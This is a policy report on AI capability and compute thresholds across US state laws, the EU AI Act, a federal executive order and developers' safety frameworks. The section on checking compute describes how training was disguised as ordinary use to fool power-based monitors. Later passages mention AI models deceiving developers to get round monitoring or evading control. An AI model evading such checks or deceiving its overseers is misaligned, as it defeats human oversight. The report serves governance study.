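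Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 if experiments are included, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon account for a large share of the total. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add a very different amount of ability from one used for pre-training.

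### Designing a product to fit the limit

US export controls on chips provide the best-documented case of a company designing a product around a numeric limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

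Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Nvidia then introduced the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same score but a transfer rate of 400, and later made a similar version of its faster H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
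| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer rate from its test. A chip now met the test if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density condition, a manufacturer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones to stay under the threshold.

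Nvidia complied with the rule as written. The 2022 test covered only chips that met both conditions, so the company only had to change the one that mattered less to its customers. The American state laws likewise require a safety framework only from developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a company that stays below either avoids that duty. The bureau took a year to change its test, even though it could do so by regulation, and the states would have to amend their statutes.

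### How an outsider checks the figure

An outsider can estimate training compute from a model's design and data, from the hardware and how long it ran, from a cloud provider's records, or from public information.

Calculating compute from a model's design and training data is the most exact method, but it needs the numbers that developers guard most closely. For the open model Apertus, the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. *Apertus* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24, which is 7% higher. A wrong input can cause a much larger error than the formula does. If a model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token and an outsider counts them all, the estimate is ten times too high. The outsider also has to trust that the developer has listed every training run.

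The hardware method needs the company's chip records and the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Suppose an inspector learns that a company ran 35,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days:

35,000 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) = 2.72 × 10^26 operations at full speed

The run would have taken about 8.2 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and about 1.09 × 10^26 at 40%. The total crosses the American threshold at just under 37% utilisation. An inspector who knows everything except the utilisation therefore can't tell whether the law applies.

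Published utilisation figures differ by more than those ten percentage points. EngGPT2, another open model, took about 250,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 operations. At the A100's peak speed, that implies utilisation of about 20%. The same calculation for Apertus, with about 6 million chip-hours, gives roughly 32%. For its large model, *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 operations out of a possible 7.1 × 10^23, or about 65%. Its developers based this estimate on utilisation measured while training a smaller model. Their estimate would have been less than half as large if they had assumed 30% throughout. The difference doesn't matter for EngGPT2 and Thomson, which are far below the European threshold of 10^25, but it does for Apertus. An outsider who assumed 50% utilisation for the same Apertus chip-hours would get about 1.07 × 10^25,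 just over the threshold.

Running time is also uncertain. The figure of 6 million chip-hours for Apertus excludes failures, downtime and loading the model. Its developers say that a realistic schedule would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. An outsider who estimated the compute from the number of chips and the training dates would overestimate it by almost half, even with the right utilisation.

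The result also depends on the precision of the numbers used in training. Many chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the inspector has to know which the developer used. Developers also often repeat part of a calculation to save memory, and repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The EU leaves the repeated operations out of its count, while the state laws don't mention them.

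A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model. This is one reason Heim and Koessler consider compute externally verifiable. The records are most useful for showing that a company did not reach the threshold. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes at least 27.8 million chip-hours, so a customer who rented less time than that can't have reached the threshold on those chips. The 35,000 chips above ran for 75.6 million chip-hours in total, so rental records alone can't show whether that run reached it. A company may also split its work among several providers, or use its own data centre instead of a provider's.

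The records also don't show what the compute was used for. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to the media reports behind Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so total capacity can greatly overstate the compute used in a final training run. A developer could also understate a run by deliberately misreporting it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve customers while the whole site trains one model. A cloud provider might notice this from the way the chips communicate, but it would have more trouble detecting a developer that passed off successive stages of one long run as unrelated projects.

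Public estimates need no access, but they combine all of these errors. Suppose an analyst of the same 90-day run knew the number of chips and the running time only to within 20%, and knew only that utilisation was between 25% and 50%. The estimate would range from 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^26. The analyst could tell that the model exceeds the European threshold, but not whether it exceeds the American one.

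### Checking compute without seeing the model

Researchers have begun testing ways to verify a developer's use of compute without access to its code, data or model. None of these tests has yet confirmed the total compute used for a frontier model.

One approach measures the electric current a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise mixed small updates to the model with a lot of ordinary use. Software trained on the other disguises detected it only 48% to 88% of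 the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power at each update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method. His software learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 with a small model, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weak point is the recording it learns from. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the software missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem.

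These tests identify the type of work a chip is doing, so they could expose a developer that claims its chips are serving customers when they are training a model. An inspector would still need the hardware method to count the operations. Both experiments used a single chip, and the inspector needs physical access to it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated power data to consider a meter for a whole data centre.

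Counters on a chip can also record how many operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they were built for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore considers them suitable for cooperative companies but weak against cheating. For stronger assurance, it favours a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. How much this would slow computation is still unknown.

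Cryptography would give the strongest evidence. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the run. If the certificate covered every step from the random starting values to the finished model, an outsider could work out how much compute those steps used. The certificate would not cover the compute used to generate training data, which the EU also counts. Other proofs show only that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance, not how much compute it took to train.

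Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing time, and the tests are far below frontier scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers fourteen model configurations, but it timed individual operations on one A100 with artificial data and calculated each model's total from those timings. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving how a model was produced, including the computation used, as a longer-term goal.

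Repeating only part of the work takes less computing power. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer stores digital fingerprints of the model's state during fine-tuning. A checker can then load one block of the process into a secure part of a processor, rerun it and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences. This confirms that the recorded steps happened, but it can't reveal a run that the developer never recorded.

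For now, a regulator has to ask the provider for records to get the figure. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to protect the trade secrets it receives, so a provider can't withhold its parameter count from the Commission just because competitors would value it.

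## How do laws describe dangerous capabilities in words?

The American state laws define danger by the harm a model might cause, while the EU AI Act defines it mainly by comparison with the most advanced models. A federal executive order of June 2026 relies on a secret threshold for hacking ability. None of these texts gives a level of ability that an outsider could test a model against.

### The American definition of catastrophic risk

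Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- provides expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
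- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A catastrophic risk must meet both parts of the definition, the scale of the harm and the model's conduct. The summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. Under that reading, any expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, however little harm could result. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill uses California's definition, and New York's final law follows it.

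A reviewer could test some parts of the definition before any harm occurs, but others only afterwards.

| Part of the definition | Before any harm | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Which dangers the developer considered, and how likely it thought them | Whether a court agrees with the developer |
| Material contribution | Uplift on tasks that resemble part of an attack | What the model added to the actual attack |
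| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Only estimates | The count |
| Single incident | Very little | Whether several harms belong together |
| Expert-level assistance | How the model's answers compare with specialists' | Whether the attacker received and used such help |
| No meaningful human oversight | How much a model does alone in a simulation | How closely anyone supervised it |
| Evading control | Behaviour in a controlled test | Whether the model escaped control in real use |
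| Exclusion for public information | Whether a search finds the same material | Which material the attacker used |

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it gives no probability, so a reviewer has no legal figure to compare with Northmere's estimate of how many attacks N-3 would add. The statute also doesn't specify how much help amounts to a material contribution, or whether help counts when the attacker would probably have succeeded without it.

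The casualty and damage figures are exact, but it is not always obvious what counts toward them. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen data could count. A fall in a company's share price does not count, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

The limit to one incident matters most when harm builds up in small amounts. Suppose that copies of N-3, acting on their own, steal $40 million from each of 30 banks over a year. The total is $1.2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether thefts by copies of the same model count as one.

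"Expert-level assistance" is the part of the definition closest to a capability threshold. An evaluator could give the same questions to N-3 and to specialists, then have other specialists grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The statute does not specify which specialists to use, which questions to ask or how close the scores must be. Expert-level assistance is also different from uplift. Northmere's study measured uplift, meaning how much N-3 helped the graduates, but did not compare N-3's help with an expert's. A model could help novices a great deal without matching an expert, or could match an expert on questions that attackers don't need to ask.

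For cyberattacks and other crimes, the definition depends on how independently the model acts. If a hacker has N-3 write every line of malicious code but chooses the targets and approves each step, the attack probably falls outside this part of the definition, however much damage it does, because the hacker is supervising the model. The listed crimes also include murder and theft, which depend on intent, and the statute doesn't explain how to judge intent when a model carries out the act.

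### What the definition leaves out

SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The second exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The exclusion for public information matters more in practice. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Northmere can therefore defend N-3's answers by pointing to textbooks and websites, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. This makes the exclusion resemble an uplift study that compares N-3 with an internet search.

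Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. The steps for making a pathogen might be scattered over a hundred papers, while N-3 puts them in order and explains where beginners go wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the user through making one. By that reasoning, N-3's organised version isn't substantially similar to its scattered sources, though the statute doesn't settle the point.

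The definition also affects which incidents developers must report. Three of SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, so the theft of N-3's weights wouldn't count unless it led to death or bodily injury. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

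SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Vague terms make that exception easier to use. Northmere could defend a statement that N-3 poses no "material" risk by showing it had reasonable grounds for its reading of "material", even if a regulator would have read the word differently.

### Thresholds with no minimum level

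SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe capability thresholds, among other things, and these may have several tiers. Illinois SB 315 has the same clause. Neither law sets a minimum level for the thresholds, names the tests a developer must run or specifies which safeguards must follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards".

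If Northmere raised its biology threshold far above N-3's level, it would have to publish the change within 30 days and justify it, but it wouldn't need any agency's approval.

Northmere faces some pressure not to set its thresholds too high. Its framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A threshold far above its competitors' would be conspicuous, and the company would have to defend it in public. But the clause only requires Northmere to describe its approach to those standards and doesn't make any particular standard binding.

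When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models. A reader can compare a reported result with the developer's threshold if the threshold is precise enough, but can't tell from a summary whether the test was any good. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

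### Europe's comparison with the most advanced models

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The definition covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, could spread at scale, and could significantly affect the EU market. That effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than the American definition, which doesn't cover large-scale discrimination, for example.

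The EU AI Act judges high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the world's most advanced model has them even if it is harmless. A model two years behind that could help someone make a weapon may not have them. An outsider can compare two released models on the same benchmarks, but a higher score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria by which the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. The California expert group's report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, summarises them:

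- the number of parameters and the size of the training data
- the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
- the model's reach in the EU market, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex's criteria also include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex sets no pass mark for any benchmark and assigns no weights to its criteria. Its clearest number is 10,000 business users, but this measures popularity, and the provider holds the customer records. Outsiders can run capability tests if they have access to the model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk despite falling below the numerical thresholds.

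### The Code of Practice's risk tiers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can assess and mitigate systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show that they comply with the Act by other means.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American definition doesn't include manipulation, and the two also differ on the dangers they share. For weapons, the Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the damage they could do, which is closer to uplift than to "expert-level assistance". For cyber offence, it includes models that help human attackers, so it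 covers the hacker who supervises N-3 at every step.

For each of the four risks, the provider must define risk tiers by what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. Every tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider also describes the safeguards each tier requires and sets acceptance criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. It must allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, or hold back or withdraw the model where necessary.

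Suppose Northmere sets its first biology tier at 10 percentage points of uplift on its planning task and its second at 40. N-3, with 15 points, has reached the first tier but not the second. Both tiers are measurable, and the second is still above the model's score, so they have the form the Code requires. But the Code doesn't specify whether the second tier should be at 40 points or 25, whether the planning task is a good one, or how large the safety margin should be. Northmere makes those choices and proposes how much risk is acceptable.

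In Europe, unlike in California, Northmere has to justify these choices to a regulator that can challenge them. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. The AI Office can ask whether a tier is appropriate, not only whether the company followed it. The public may see less than in California, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An outside researcher may therefore be able to read Northmere's Californian framework but not the full argument for its European tiers.

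### How California narrowed its text

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required more than descriptions from developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against "critical harm". Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and regulations.

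The bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is no more exact than "material", but the prohibition would have let a court decide that a developer had set its threshold in the wrong place. Under SB 53, a developer that follows a lax framework can comply.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even for basic functions. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how capabilities were developing. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the focus on large models but dropped SB 1047's prohibition and most of its duties.

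SB 53 itself changed considerably between the July version, which a California State Assembly analysis describes along with proposed amendments, and the enacted text.

| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Carrying one out without meaningful human oversight |
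| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Changes to coverage | The Attorney General could make them by regulation | The Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature |
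| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030, under a proposed amendment | None |

Lowering the casualty figure widened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The thefts from 30 banks might have counted as one "scheme", and the hacker who supervised N-3 would have fallen under "assist in a cyberattack".

The July bill also separately defined "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of the listed things. Legislators later made this list part of the definition of catastrophic risk, where it now describes what a model does in an incident, not what it is able to do. The July bill didn't attach duties to a dangerous capability alone, but its definition gave evaluators a legal description of an ability they could have tried to test for.

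Other deletions made developers' claims harder to check. The July text required a developer to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. If a third party had tested the model, the developer also had to disclose how much access the tester had, whether it was independent and what limits it worked under. The enacted law only requires developers to summarize how much third-party evaluators took part. Another proposed amendment would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their thresholds. The final text requires them to summarize assessment results, but does not expressly require them to say that a model crossed a threshold.

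The enacted law also dropped a provision in the July bill that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Instead, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. These may include criteria based on a model's capabilities instead of compute or revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California could therefore still adopt its own capability threshold.

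According to the committee's September analysis, the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. It didn't win over the largest companies. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic supported it, according to Tran (2025) in *Governing Frontier AI*. But several critics of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic.

### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

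New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting largely on its own.

That version had a more detailed test of causation than California's. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as narrower than the Californian standard. A reviewer would still have needed an actual incident to apply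 most of the test, but its questions would have been clearer than whether a model "materially" contributed.

The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with one modelled on California's, which has a lower casualty figure and so covers smaller disasters. It also removed the prohibition on deployment. New York can therefore no longer penalise a developer for releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and now relies mainly on published frameworks and reports.

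### The federal threshold for hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials. This could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model crosses it, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model.

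The White House executive order sets a threshold for hacking but none for biological weapons or loss of control. Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies as a covered model, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing requirement.

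The criteria aren't public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The order also doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", though the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the classified process to produce a definition. The administration finalised its framework for the reviews by the start of August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

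Outsiders can read the order and check whether the government has announced the required steps, but they can't check whether a particular model crossed the threshold. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said so. Independent evaluators could test a released model on public hacking tasks, but they would have no official threshold to compare the score with. They also couldn't check whether the NSA treated similar models from different companies alike.

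The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Outsiders can't assess the criteria while they remain secret. Hickok adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

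Some of this secrecy has a security reason. Hickok acknowledges that publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the threshold while keeping the assessment methods classified. Export controls have long worked this way, with public figures for encryption key length or computer hardware performance.

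The comparison with encryption is limited because a developer has to test a model to measure its hacking ability, while a manufacturer can read the length of an encryption key from its product's design. A published score would mean little without the test that produces it. De Mooy's proposal allows for this by including a public compute or capability screen alongside the classified tests. If the screen used an open benchmark, a developer could tell when to expect a review, and outsiders could repeat that initial test on a released model even though the government's final assessment stayed secret.

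## How do developers define the thresholds that the laws leave to them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's main safety policy no longer covers them. A few of these thresholds include numbers, but none comes with a specified test for whether a model has crossed it.

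The current texts are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its Google DeepMind laboratory. Two of them may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published the new version yet and was still rating models by the old levels in November. Anthropic is considering an update to its policy to keep the development of frontier models under human control, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News).

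OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and it needs safeguards during development too. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower ones, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

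Anthropic pairs each threshold with the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It doesn't promise to adopt the industry-wide safeguards if its competitors don't. The first version of the policy was stricter. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

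### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Who gets help | Task | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people | Not stated | Same |
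| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
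| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out Google's "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |
| Google, critical level | Same | Same | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google's two levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern helping almost the same kind of person, but OpenAI's covers creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. A model that could guide a graduate through growing a pathogen but couldn't help spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

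Northmere's uplift study measured only a planning task, so it would not establish whether a model meets the threshold in any of the three frameworks. To apply OpenAI's threshold, someone would have to judge whether people who can plan the work can also do it in a laboratory. To apply Anthropic's, they would also have to consider deployment. Google's critical level requires an estimate of the harm that would follow, based on reference scenarios that the framework doesn't describe.

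Anthropic is the most specific about new weapons. It gives the example of a team with millions of dollars, and says the model would have to replace the knowledge of hundreds of specialists. It has changed this threshold more than once. In March 2025 the threshold concerned help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and in May 2026 Anthropic revised the version in its current policy to better match the danger it had in mind.

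The companies' definitions of severe harm also differ greatly from the legal one. An attack that killed 200 people would be well above California's figure of 50 but well below OpenAI's "thousands". Google gives no figure for either "severe" or "significant". Anthropic deliberately doesn't adopt any statutory definition of "catastrophic". It uses the word in what it calls its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

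### The 2021 baseline

OpenAI defines its High level for weapons by comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the comparison leaves out the chatbots that a novice could use today.

A fixed date prevents the baseline from rising with each new model. Suppose that 20% of graduates finish Northmere's planning task with the tools of 2021, 32% with a rival's chatbot and 35% with N-3. N-3 adds 15 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools but only three compared with the rival's chatbot, a gain Northmere could easily dismiss as too small to matter. If every developer used the latest chatbot as its baseline, twenty models in a row could raise the completion rate from 20% to 80% without any of them seeming to help much, because each would add only three points.

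Google's baseline has a similar effect because it excludes all generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline of 2023 models, so it already accounts for some help from AI.

The drawback is that a baseline from 2021 gets harder to recreate. An evaluator can forbid the control group to use chatbots, but search engines now show AI-written answers and the web contains a great deal of AI-generated text. Participants may also have learned things from a chatbot before the study began. If these make the control group do better than it would have in 2021, the study will understate the model's uplift over the 2021 baseline.

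Competitors' models can still affect what a developer does after its own model crosses a threshold. Google considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a similar model is already available with weak safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment.

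Anthropic also allows arguments that its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. When such an argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. A reviewer therefore has to look at both the fixed comparison that determines whether a model has crossed the threshold and the current comparison that may determine how the developer responds.

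### Cyberattacks

| Threshold | Who gets help | Task | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale | Severe, as for weapons |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody; the model works without human intervention | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated | Same |
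| Google, critical level | Not stated | High-impact cyberattacks | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No threshold | | | |

OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do. OpenAI considered possible harm when it chose the level, but an evaluator can apply it without estimating harm. The evaluator can put the model in a simulated company network with reasonable defences and see whether it completes an attack unaided.

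Google's level describes what would happen if people used the model. Expected harm is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all the attacks people attempt. To find the added harm, Google has to estimate this total twice, once with the model and once without any generative AI. The answer therefore depends on attackers and defences as well as the model.

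One model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. Suppose that N-3 can break into the networks of medium-sized companies by itself, which puts it at OpenAI's High level. Criminals who got hold of it would carry out 1,000 more ransom attacks a year, each costing the victim $200,000. N-3 is no help, however, against the power grids and hospital systems where an attack could do severe damage. The added loss is 1,000 × $200,000 = $200 million a year, without a single severe attack. On the natural reading of Google's threshold, N-3 stays below it. (Google doesn't specify whether many small losses can add up to harm "at severe scale".)

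A model could also fall short of OpenAI's High level and still add to expected harm at severe scale. For example, it might be unable to complete any attack alone but able to explain one obscure industrial control system well enough to help a skilled group shut down a power grid.

Google says it finds its "capability levels" by identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, but the published wording of this level describes only the harm, not the abilities. An outsider with access to N-3 could repeat the network test for OpenAI's threshold, but would also need to know about the attackers to test Google's.

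OpenAI's use of its Critical level shows that the rating depends little on who has the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its model Astra. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

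In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released only to vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and to help build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes. Each flaw the model finds is evidence of its ability and counts towards OpenAI's threshold, but finding a flaw may reduce expected harm if a defender fixes it before an attacker can use it. Google expects automated defence to limit the damage if someone stole a model that had reached its cyber level.

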